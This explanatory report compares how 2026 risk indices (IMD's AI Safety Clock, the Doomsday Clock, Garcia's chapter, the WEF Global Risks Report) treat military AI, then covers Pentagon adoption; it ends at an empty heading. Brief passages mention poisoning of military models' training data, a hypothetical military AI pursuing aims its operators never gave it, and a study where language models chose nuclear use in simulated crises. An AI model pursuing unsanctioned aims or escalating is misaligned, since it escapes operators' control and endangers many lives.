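# Military AI and its place in AI risk assessments from 2026

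## What is military AI, and what does a risk assessment do?

Military AI means the machine-learning systems that armed forces use. In machine learning, software picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Armed forces use it to draft documents, plan repairs, sort drone footage, propose targets and guide weapons. The Pentagon is building more than 300 projects with AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a news account of an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for the US Congress.

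Published assessments of catastrophic and geopolitical risk have begun to include separate sections on military AI. These assessments range from a symbolic clock that a panel of experts resets to long reports with hundreds of footnotes. "Risk" and "AI" do not mean the same thing in all of them, so both terms need explaining first.

### Military AI by function

Whether military AI is dangerous depends heavily on the job it does. Much of an army's work is paperwork and supply, where an error usually wastes money, causes a delay or leaves a spare part missing. Software is an exception, because code written in an office can end up in a weapon. MeriTalk reported in *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* that since September 8, 2026, Pentagon developers have had to treat AI-written code as unverified, and that a person must review and approve any AI-made change to safety-critical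 functions.

Intelligence analysis turns satellite images, intercepted messages and public data into a picture of what the other side is doing. A system can miss a real troop movement or find one that isn't there. An adversary can also cause the mistake on purpose. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks* (2026), describes data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data that a model learns from, and warns that the damage may stay hidden until a crisis sets it off. (The Federation is a think tank that scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded in 1945.)

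A decision-support system goes further by sorting data and recommending options, such as targets, to a person who decides. If the recommendation is wrong and the person follows it, a strike can hit the wrong building. The person should catch the error, but people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The congressional auditors surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and tools that help with tactical decisions. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, KJZZ reported. A careful team should find risks, so it is more worrying that three officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment.

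An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its typical failure is an "unintended engagement", which the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The department's list of causes includes coding errors, poor interaction between operator and machine, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. The department promises an acceptable level of risk that still lets the weapon do its job, rather than the lowest possible level. As of spring 2026, there was no public record of the department using a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) inside such a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

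Cyber operations, the attack and defence of computer networks, fall outside that directive. AI can speed up both the search for weak points and the writing of code to exploit them. The main worry is that an attack will spread further than intended. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of NotPetya, malware from 2017 that did not depend on AI, which copied itself from network to network and did damage far beyond its original target. A victim who cannot tell who attacked, or why, may also retaliate against the wrong state.

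Errors in the last function, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), could do the most harm. NC3 systems warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. A false alarm could push leaders towards a launch, while a missed warning or a lost order could leave them unable to respond, which weakens the threat of retaliation that deterrence depends on.

An error in one of these functions can spread to others. Suppose an image-sorting tool mislabels a vehicle. The label feeds a target recommendation, an officer approves it, and a missile destroys the vehicle, which turns out to be a command post that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy may well conclude that the strike was meant to disarm it. It is therefore hard to judge how much harm an error can do from the function in which it starts, and an assessment that covers only "killer robots" misses most of the ways military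 AI could cause such harm.

### Human in the loop, human on the loop

Arguments about control mostly use two phrases. A human is *in the loop* if they must approve each action before the system takes it, and *on the loop* if they watch the system act by itself and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories. "Semi-autonomous" weapons have a human in the loop, "human-supervised" weapons have a human on the loop, and weapons with full autonomy have neither. The Pentagon also classes supervised weapons as autonomous because they choose their own targets.

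A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only what an operator has selected, but the operator may select a whole group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and leave the rest to the weapon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is hard to tell from the current definitions whether the swarm may hunt the tanks down one at a time, or who would be responsible for a mistake.

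The Pentagon's definition of "autonomous" depends on what the operator does, not on how advanced the technology is. It arguably covers the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar emitters, but it doesn't cover a state-of-the-art model that draws up a list of a thousand targets for an officer to approve.

Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop depends as much on the operator's orders as on the engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can fly the whole mission by itself. But Just Security noted that Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on whether to attack, which would put the human in the loop. Changing the operating procedure moves the same drone from one category to the other without any visible change in hardware, which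 makes the risk hard to assess from outside. A government can announce that it keeps humans in the loop, and rivals have almost no way to check.

US policy does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that a commander can meet this standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. By July 2026 the White House had ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the categories may change.

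Even a person who is firmly in the loop may add little. The test in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet by the Federation of American Scientists, is whether that person can exercise judgment. Someone with ten seconds to decide and no access to the underlying data probably can't.

### Hazards, risks and the people who assess them

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. Risk combines how likely that harm is with how bad it would be. An early-warning program that sometimes mistakes reflected sunlight for a missile launch is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how often the program errs, whether anybody acts on the error and what they do.

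Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a global scale, such as nuclear war. Geopolitical risk is the risk of conflict or breakdown in relations between states. The two overlap, but each can occur without the other, as with a border war that doesn't threaten the world or a pandemic that involves no conflict between states. Military AI falls under both, which is one reason it appears in such different publications. The Federation of American Scientists measures severity by the number of deaths, but also by how long the harm lasts and how deeply it affects political, economic and social systems.

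People who set out to assess such risks do it in roughly five ways.

| Kind of assessment | Who makes it | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | A panel of experts | The members' judgement of recent events | One reading of overall danger |
| Perception survey | An organisation that polls leaders or specialists | The respondents' opinions | A ranking of concerns |
| Narrative report | A think tank or group of researchers | Published research, interviews, workshops | Chains of cause and effect, often with no number |
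| Government threat assessment | Intelligence agencies | Secret and public information, mostly about foreign actors | A written judgement of who might do harm, and how |
| Safety framework | An AI developer | Tests of the company's own models | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and what the company does when a model crosses one |

The first two kinds are risk indices in the broad sense of regularly published readings or rankings of risk, whether set by experts, a survey or a formula. They are easy to quote but hard to interpret. A clock combines nuclear weapons, climate, disease and technology into one position of the hands, so readers can't tell how much of the danger comes from AI. A risk can rise in a survey ranking because the world has become more dangerous or because respondents have been reading more about the subject, and readers can't tell which from the ranking alone.

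Narrative reports are better at describing mechanisms. One of them, *Converging Risks*, drew on workshops attended by more than 300 people, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The participants brought a lot of expertise, but people who attend workshops on AI and global risk are not a random sample of opinion. Government threat assessments can draw on secrets that no think tank has access to, but they cover what other states and groups might do and seldom list their own country's software among the dangers. Safety frameworks are the only kind of assessment built mainly on experiments, but the experiments test what a model can do rather than whether an army uses it well.

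### Risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Converging Risks* organises its argument around a formula that is common in American national security work, including at the Department of Homeland Security:

**Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence**

Threat covers the actors who might do harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers weaknesses in machines, institutions or the people who operate them that let a threat take effect. Consequence is the harm that follows. Because the terms multiply, reducing any one of them reduces the risk in proportion, and reducing one to zero removes the risk. The Federation of American Scientists gives polio as an example. Vaccination made populations far less vulnerable and left the virus fewer people to spread through, so the risk fell sharply even though the virus survived. With nuclear weapons, hotlines between capitals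 made misunderstanding less likely, and arms treaties limited how much destruction a war could cause.

On this account, AI stands out because it may raise all three terms at once. It can raise threat by extending what hostile states and groups are able to do. It raises vulnerability by adding opaque, tightly connected software to already complicated systems, and it raises consequence by shortening the time available to respond and making failures harder to fix.

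Moderate increases in all three factors can produce a large increase in risk because the factors are multiplied together. In a hypothetical example, if AI raised one factor by half and left the others alone, risk would also rise by half. If it raised all three by half, risk would be about 3.4 times the original level (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375).

Now suppose AI raises threat and consequence by half but also helps defenders find and repair their weak points, so that vulnerability falls by a third. The product is 1.5, less than half of the previous figure. *Converging Risks* covers both defensive and offensive uses of AI, and it claims that AI *may* raise all three factors. Whether it does so in a given army is an empirical question that can't be answered with the formula.

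To use the formula as an equation, analysts would have to measure each factor on a scale where ratios are meaningful. Scores from one to five don't meet this requirement, because a four is not necessarily twice as bad as a two. Civilian risk analysts can sometimes get usable figures from long records of fires or equipment failures. For military AI, the records are short and patchy, much of the information is secret, and there are few if any cases of AI-supported nuclear decisions to learn from. Analysts must therefore rely on simulations, exercises in which staff play the attacker, and extrapolation from other fields. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that each of these methods has limits.

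Multiplying separate estimates also assumes that the factors don't depend on one another, but in a military contest they do. Suppose, again for illustration, that the world is equally likely to be calm or in crisis, and that all three factors equal 1 in calm and 2 in crisis. Each factor averages 1.5, so multiplying the averages gives about 3.4. But the actual risk is 1 in calm and 8 in crisis, which averages 4.5, so the analyst's estimate would be a quarter too low. The error can also go the other way. If a state protects one system and its enemy turns to another, the analyst will overestimate what the protection achieved.

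One factor can sometimes turn into another. A military AI system with broad access and weak supervision is a vulnerability. If it starts to pursue aims its operators never gave it, as some researchers fear more capable systems might, it also becomes a threat, and the analyst can no longer assign it to a single factor. The Federation of American Scientists discusses this case and says that the formula is best understood as "a heuristic, and not a literal equation".

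Accidents cause a further problem. *Converging Risks* breaks threat down into intent × capability. Taken literally, this makes the threat, and therefore the whole risk, zero whenever nobody intends harm, which can't be right for a war that begins with a false alarm. Counting the standing hostility between two nuclear powers as intent would avoid the zero, but that hostility is there every day, so it doesn't explain why the alarm went off on one day and not another. The formula fits a terrorist or hacker looking for a way to do damage much better than it fits two frightened governments that would both prefer not to fight.

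## What do risk indices say about military AI?

Four regular publications on global risk discuss military AI in their latest editions. IMD's AI Safety Clock covers only AI, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Doomsday Clock covers all man-made threats. The World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report ranks risks by survey, and the Global Challenges Foundation's Global Catastrophic Risks report describes them without a score. The four differ a good deal over which military uses are dangerous and what counts as evidence, but three of them identify nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as an especially dangerous place for an AI error.

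### The IMD AI Safety Clock

The business school IMD's *AI Safety Clock* is about what it calls "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. By IMD's definition, the uncontrolled kind also works without supervision, adapts to new situations and acts in the physical world. Midnight is the point at which such a system could seriously harm humanity. Military AI is therefore relevant to the clock only as one route to that point, and the clock does not measure the danger of war.

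The reading depends on three dimensions: sophistication, or how well AI systems reason and solve problems; autonomy, or how far they work without people; and execution, or what they can do in the world. IMD reasons that even a brilliant and independent system poses limited risk if it can't carry out its plans. Armed drones, power grids or factory robots would all let it do so, so IMD groups weapons with humanoid robots and infrastructure under execution.

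IMD runs a proprietary dashboard that draws on more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and its staff add desk research and expert opinion. The technology topics they follow include "AI weaponization", chips, robots and language models. They also look at regulation, including the rules that AI companies set for themselves. IMD describes the clock as a way to communicate risk rather than a prediction. The clock has only moved forward so far, though good regulation could move it back.

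The clock face covers an hour, from 11 p.m. to midnight, so a move of a few minutes is fairly large. The announcements don't divide the minutes among causes, military or otherwise.

The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. At the time, IMD saw little effect of AI on the physical world, although its explanatory notes already mentioned AI-powered weapons in Gaza and Russian anti-drone systems in Ukraine.

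Three months later, on December 18, IMD (2024) moved the clock to 26 minutes. Most of the military reasons it gave were business deals. OpenAI had appointed a retired general who had run the National Security Agency to its board and agreed to work with Anduril on counter-drone systems. Anthropic had arranged with Amazon and the data-analysis company Palantir to supply its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies. Meta had changed its rules to allow military uses of Llama, a model that outsiders can download and run. The school warned that such deals could speed up an arms race and hand control to autonomous systems in dangerous situations, but none of its examples involved a weapon that had escaped human control.

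The clock next moved on February 25, 2025, to 24 minutes. In a review of the clock's first year, IMD (2025) attributed the move to five causes: cheap and powerful open-source models, the spread of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), heavy American and Chinese investment, deregulation in the United States, and a shift among companies from safety to sales. Weaponisation isn't one of the five, but the review's summary table lists it under execution, so it is hard to tell how much it influenced the move.

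Military AI was much more prominent on September 19, 2025, when IMD moved the clock to 20 minutes and put weaponisation in the headline. The four-minute move was the largest so far. IMD cited Ukraine's search for billions in new investment for arms, including domestically built drones, and reports that Chinese companies and universities were developing AI for the People's Liberation Army. It also cited a Chinese military parade with AI drones, uncrewed vehicles and underwater systems. A parade is weak evidence of what works in combat, because a government chooses what to show, and IMD reported that experts saw the display partly as a message of deterrence. IMD also listed China's progress with gallium nitride semiconductors, which concerns the electronics in weapons and isn't an advance in AI.

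On March 16, 2026, IMD (2026) moved its clock two minutes closer, to 18 minutes to midnight, and cited more specific military evidence than for any earlier move. The evidence included Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's plan to make the Pentagon an "AI-first warfighting force" and contracts worth up to $200 million each for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. IMD also described the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, which refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It cited figures on Ukraine's drone production and the success rate of strikes with AI navigation, as well as a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in which language models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. It also noted that the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

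In 18 months the clock moved 11 minutes, and the military evidence behind it shifted from company partnerships to weapons, government strategy and claims about results in combat. Most of that evidence still concerns AI that people direct. The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about what officials could do with a model, and Ukrainian drones with AI navigation fly missions that soldiers give them. Military uses like these matter to a clock about uncontrolled AI because they expand what a future system could do if people lost control of it.

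Errors by systems that follow instructions are harder to classify. A targeting tool that gives an officer a wrong address need not be especially sophisticated, autonomous or able to act in the physical world. Yet IMD does worry about such cases, and listed the growing role of AI in military decision-making, "where mistakes or misuse could have far-reaching consequences", among the factors that might decide the clock's next move. The school's web page still showed 18 minutes on September 5, 2026. That reading is based on developments between October 2025 and March 2026, so it doesn't account for anything armed forces did over the summer.

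### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is the older model for these indices. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the University of Chicago founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945, and the magazine introduced the clock two years later. The Science and Security Board, a panel of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, now sets the clock once a year after consulting a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), released on January 27, reports that the panel moved the clock from 89 seconds to 85, the closest it had ever been to midnight.

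Midnight here represents a global catastrophe caused by any human-made technology. The board's reasons were mostly political. It saw Russia, China and the United States becoming more aggressive and nationalistic while cooperation between them broke down. It also cited three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, the approaching end of the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, record levels of carbon dioxide and new biological dangers. The board gave military AI a single sentence, observing that all three powers are building AI into their defence sectors despite the potential dangers.

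Military AI is much more prominent among the proposed remedies. One of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' four recommendations is that the United States, Russia and China discuss guidelines for AI in their armed forces, particularly in nuclear command and control. The other three deal with nuclear arsenals and testing, biological threats, and fossil fuels. Perhaps the board chose military AI because talks on it seem achievable, but it didn't explain its choice.

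The board discusses military AI most fully in one paragraph of a companion text, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026). The other eight paragraphs cover topics such as deepfakes, science budgets, satellites and missile defence. The board says armed forces increasingly use AI for command and control, operational planning, logistics, autonomous systems, cybersecurity, digital forensics and ordinary business operations. It calls logistics and planning "relatively benign" and command and control potentially "problematic". It is most concerned about the use of AI in decisions to use weapons, especially nuclear weapons.

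The distinction between benign and problematic uses is useful because the clock shouldn't move whenever an army buys new inventory software. But the board applies it to only part of its list. It doesn't class autonomous systems or cybersecurity as either, although both can do harm without involving nuclear command. Planning is also a doubtful member of the benign group, because an army might use the term both for a program that works out fuel deliveries and for one that recommends which bridges to destroy first.

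The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists relied for evidence on a statement by the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. He had said that a human will always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI could conceivably become part of the systems that support that decision. The Bulletin's board accepted the assurance but still saw a serious danger that a leader might depend too heavily on "black-box" software, whose reasoning people can't inspect. Such overreliance is called automation bias, and its consequences could be worst in nuclear decisions. The commander was describing what might happen, so his remark is evidence that an official is open to the idea, not that any particular system is in use.

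The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), the companion text on nuclear risk, adds surprisingly little about military AI. It mentions the subject once, as an example of the major powers' contest for superiority, alongside the races to settle the moon and to put weapons in space. It discusses arsenals, missile defence and threats by leaders at length, but not AI in early warning or in the systems that carry launch orders. Military AI has only a small part in the published reasoning for moving the clock by four seconds.

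### Global Catastrophic Risks 2026

The Global Challenges Foundation gives military AI far more space. The only AI chapter in its report on the greatest threats to humanity is entirely about military decision-making. The chapter does not cover engineered pathogens or an AI system that escapes its developers. The foundation says it aims to raise awareness and encourage international cooperation, and it argues for stronger global institutions. It does not give AI a score or probability.

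The sole author of the chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* is Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University who sits on the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain and advises the foundation. According to Garcia (2026), the danger begins with decision-support systems, some of which the Bulletin's board would class as harmless planning tools. These systems work faster than human staff, so rivals adopt similar ones to avoid falling behind. Everyone then has less time to decide, and commanders rely on the systems' recommendations instead of waiting for careful analysis. If a system fails, is hacked or meets a situation unlike its training data, the military acts on its error before anyone catches it.

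This account allows for a war that no one wants, so it covers the accidents that a formula based on hostile intent handles badly. It also applies without autonomous weapons, because people can approve every step and still lose control of the crisis as a whole.

Garcia writes in *AI in military decision-making*, the longer essay in the same chapter, that armed forces buy these systems to reduce uncertainty, but that the systems bring uncertainties of their own. An enemy can tamper with the data, and software that did well in tests may behave unpredictably in the field. A model trained mainly on one region or opponent may fail badly with another. The systems could thus provide better information in normal conditions but make large errors more likely in unusual ones, such as crises between nuclear powers.

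Garcia considers nuclear command the gravest case and names three dangers there: false alarms from early-warning systems, new openings for cyberattack, and less confidence in a "second strike", the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that doubts its second strike has a reason to fire early. Speed makes this worse because leaders, who still give the order themselves in this scenario, may feel that they must authorise a response before they understand what is happening.

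Much of the chapter concerns a different harm, violations of international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war. These rules require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to limit civilian losses. Garcia argues that current AI lacks the contextual and ethical judgment these duties require, and that opaque software makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Those problems are serious, but an unlawful strike isn't in itself a global catastrophe. Garcia draws an indirect connection, that AI may weaken legal and moral limits on force and conflicts may then start more easily, but her chapter asserts this more than it demonstrates it.

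The wording is also stronger than in the other publications. Garcia calls machine-learning systems "inherently unreliable" and says AI has already transformed warfare. She gives no error rates and names no weapon, army or incident to support either claim. The reading list is respectable, with work from the RAND Corporation, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the UN's disarmament research institute, plus her own book, her commission's report and several magazine articles. It does not link its sources to particular statements, so readers can't easily check where a claim comes from. One entry pairs the title of a *Forbes* article about a US government shutdown and supply chains with the web address of another article about AI in war.

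Supporters of military AI expect more accurate targeting and fewer casualties, and Garcia counts faster responses and fewer deaths among its significant advantages. She observes that governments have no universally accepted framework for judging its risks, and that their secrecy about their capabilities encourages rivals to assume the worst. Her remedies include more openness between states, legal accountability and technical safeguards.

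### The Global Risks Report

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published on January 14, 2026 as the 21st in an annual series, draws on a survey with numerical results. Over 1,300 people from universities, business, government, international organisations and civil society answered it between August 12 and September 22, 2025. It covered 33 global risks, each defined as something that could harm a significant proportion of the world's economy, population or natural resources. Two of these risks are the most relevant to military AI.

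| Risk on the Forum's list | 2026 | Two years (to 2028) | Ten years (to 2036) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| State-based armed conflict | 2nd | 5th | Outside the top ten |

AI risk appears pressing now, negligible in two years and grave in ten, partly because the columns come from different questions. For 2026, respondents picked the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis that year. Armed conflict got 14% of the choices. AI got 4%, or roughly 50 people, which was enough for eighth place. For the other two columns, respondents rated the severity of every risk. A few very worried people can raise a risk's rank when each respondent picks only one, but they have little effect when everyone rates every risk.

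The climb from 30th to 5th is a better guide to opinion, because the severity question is the same for both periods. No other risk rises as far. World Economic Forum analysts suggest that AI may rank low over two years because respondents regard its dangers as distant or see them as part of more immediate risks, such as armed conflict or disinformation.

The second explanation matters for military AI because the survey has no separate entry for it. A respondent who fears that faulty software will start a nuclear war could record that fear under AI, armed conflict, "biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards", or perhaps "cyber insecurity". Another may rate AI as a severe risk over ten years because of unemployment. AI's fifth place therefore covers everything that might go wrong with AI, and the survey provides no way to separate out the military share.

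Armed conflict fell in the ten-year ranking because other risks overtook it, not because respondents expected wars to become less harmful. Environmental risks take half of the top ten places in that list. According to the World Economic Forum, the only risk whose severity score respondents expected to improve was geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals. Academics and respondents in their sixties still ranked armed conflict tenth over ten years.

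The military argument is in the report's "AI at large" section, which the World Economic Forum's staff wrote using interviews and workshops as well as the survey. The section has three themes: jobs, the loss of purpose and human control, and "military misuse or mistakes". The Forum explains in the preface that the report examines worst-case scenarios and doesn't offer predictions, so most of the military passage is about what could happen.

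The World Economic Forum begins with the war in Ukraine, where both sides have used AI in intelligence, autonomous systems and cyber operations. It expects the danger to move "from tactical to systemic" as armed forces use AI in surveillance, logistics and command. A fault in one tool could then spread through a chain of command, or through the threats and warnings states use to deter one another. The Forum includes logistics among the functions that change the risk, although the Bulletin's board considered it relatively benign. The two judgements are compatible if the concern is the connections between systems. A supply program may be harmless alone but less so when its output signals to a rival, or to another program, that an army is preparing to move.

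The World Economic Forum is unusually even-handed about human control of military AI and doesn't claim that the technology is safe with or without it. Without people firmly in the loop, AI may misidentify threats, repeat the biases in its data or behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, and an adversary may have poisoned its training data. The Forum sees further problems when people are in the loop. Generative AI can fabricate orders or battlefield footage that deceives the person in charge. People also tend to notice evidence that confirms what they already believe, and under pressure they may trust a system that isn't ready for the task.

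The Forum's main escalation scenario begins with a missile test. One side's automated early-warning system misreads the test, the other side's AI responds defensively, and a technical error starts a conflict in seconds. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists worries about a leader who trusts an AI system they can't see inside, and Garcia about a leader who has no time to think, but in the Forum's scenario the machines may act before any leader can. That would require governments to let software take some military action by itself, which is a much bigger step than using it for advice. The action could be less than a nuclear launch, since automatic missile interceptors or a sudden change in alert status might be enough to frighten the other side.

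The World Economic Forum makes a stronger claim than the Bulletin's board about current use. It states that countries are starting to use AI tools to manage nuclear stockpiles and in some areas of NC3, though the passage doesn't name the countries. The board only quoted an American commander on what was conceivable. The two may differ because of definitions, since scheduling warhead maintenance and interpreting radar signals are both "nuclear" uses of AI, but failures in each would have very different consequences.

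Competition makes each of these problems harder to fix. Major powers fear that a rival will move first, so they have reason to deploy quickly and test less. The World Economic Forum doubts that international rules or ways to verify them will arrive in time. It also considers small groups that might use AI to design biological weapons or attack infrastructure. It warns that in countries where the line between soldiers and criminals is already blurred, armed forces might blame autonomous technology for their actions and shift responsibility to loosely connected groups, making it difficult to tell who is fighting whom. None of the other three publications develops this possibility.

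The passage has eight endnotes, so its claims are easier to trace than those in Garcia's chapter, but the number of notes is not a measure of how likely the scenarios are. The Forum recommends minimum standards for safety, transparency and ethics in military AI, and thinks these would need the kind of cooperation that exists for nuclear or biological safeguards.

### Methods and readings compared

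Timing explains some of the differences. The Forum's respondents answered months before Hegseth issued his AI strategy in January 2026, and the Bulletin's board published that month but did not mention it. Of the four, only IMD's March reading covers both the strategy and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

| Publication | Method | Military content | Reading | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Clock (IMD) | Dashboard of websites and news feeds, desk research and expert judgement on sophistication, autonomy and execution | Weapons count under execution; evidence from company deals, US strategy, Ukraine, China and a nuclear crisis simulation | 18 minutes to midnight (earlier: 29, 26, 24, 20) | March 16, 2026 |
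| Doomsday Clock (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) | Judgement of an expert board, in consultation with its sponsors | Logistics and planning relatively benign; command and control potentially problematic, above all for nuclear weapons | 85 seconds to midnight, for all man-made threats | January 27, 2026 |
| Global Catastrophic Risks 2026 (Garcia) | Chapter by one specialist, with a general reading list | The entire AI chapter: decision support, compressed time, nuclear command, law and accountability | None | 2026 edition |
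| Global Risks Report 2026 (World Economic Forum) | Survey of over 1,300 people, plus interviews and workshops | One of three themes in "AI at large": errors with and without human control, rapid escalation, arms racing, non-state groups | AI risk 8th for 2026, 30th over two years, 5th over ten; no rank for military AI | January 14, 2026 (survey: August–September 2025) |

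## How far have armed forces adopted AI?

IMD moved its clock in March 2026 partly because of a government strategy, a few contracts and a claim about drone strikes. These kinds of evidence vary a lot in strength. A government can announce a system that doesn't exist yet. A contract commits money, but the software may arrive late or never. A system is fielded when ordinary units have it and can use it. Even use in combat is weak evidence that a system works well, because the people who report on it usually bought or sold it.

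By late 2026 the United States had used AI decision support in a large bombing campaign, and Ukraine was flying some drones that could finish an attack without a pilot. But most AI users in the American armed forces seem to use it for paperwork. The public evidence on China is mostly of plans and contracts rather than actual use.

### The American strategy and its deadlines

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials and commanders a strategy memo. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, named seven "pace-setting projects". Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. On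 the intelligence side, Open Arsenal is supposed to turn information about enemy equipment into weapons within hours. Project Grant is supposed to replace "static" deterrence with "dynamic pressure", a description too vague to show what the project will build. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents bring commercial AI to everyday work.

Hegseth attached deadlines to most of his orders.

| Deadline | Order |
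|---|---|
| February 8, 2026 (30 days) | Each service, combatant command and agency picks at least three further AI projects; service chiefs and combatant commanders also name an AI lead |
| April 9 (90 days) | The chief digital and AI officer sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models |
| July 8 (180 days) | Contracts for AI services include a clause allowing "any lawful use" |
| July 9 (six months) | Users demonstrate the first results of the seven projects |
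| Standing order | New models reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release |

The "any lawful use" clause led to disputes with AI companies, which a later section covers. The passages on speed matter at least as much for risk. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI doesn't quite do what its users intend. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

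Outsiders can't easily check whether the strategy is being carried out, because monthly progress reports go to two senior officials and a classified annex lists further projects. The order on new models is easier to check, since companies and the Pentagon both publicise their deals. Hegseth said in January that Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, would join GenAI.mil, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. About a month later, the Department of War promised ChatGPT in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Both arrived at the end of August. This doesn't prove that the department missed its 30-day target, because bringing in a new supplier is harder than updating a model that is already there. But Grok took seven months, which is much slower than the pace Hegseth demanded.

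### GenAI.mil and its user numbers

GenAI.mil is a web portal that gives soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini on unclassified networks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that, after adding ChatGPT and Grok, the Pentagon was offering three families of models to about 3 million people.

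The portal passed one million unique users within two months, but later usage figures are hard to reconcile. On June 12 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, claimed that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 users in December, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, repeated this as 1.5 million daily users. However, the Department of War (2026) announced that a little over 1.6 million people had used the portal at all during its first six months. For both figures to be right, nearly everyone who had ever used the portal would have to be using it daily.

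James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave a more believable figure in September. He told a conference that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Mazol also dated the 80,000 baseline to the start of Trump's second term rather than to December. If he is right, some of the growth that Michael credited to GenAI.mil may have come earlier.

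Two days after that conference, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that figure from another senior official. It is higher than Mazol's figure for the portal's whole history, so at least one of them is wrong or out of date. Mazol's is more likely to be old, because Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had already given a figure of 1.7 million at the end of June (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok might also have brought in many new users. But officials have a reason to prefer large numbers, since Hegseth's strategy makes usage one of the main measures for deciding which AI projects get funding.

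Most of the work is mundane. According to BGR, users told reporters that the portal was good for memos, slides and award paperwork, but some doubted that it could do much more. Others worried about made-up answers and leaks of sensitive data. One official called it "a collection of stovepiped commercial products", meaning tools that don't work together.

Some units have gone further. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an AI agent, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Army recruiters can use a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star to find out which waiver an applicant needs. The 100-hour figure comes from the head of the team that built the agent, and he gave no error rate, so it is unclear whether the faster work misses intrusions.

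Mazol said the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. That would bring office AI much closer to operations, because those networks hold plans and intelligence. Edwards had reported in July that several companies' tools were already running at the Pentagon's security levels for classified data. The two accounts are compatible if some classified offices had the models before the general workforce did.

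### Maven, from drone footage to a bombing campaign

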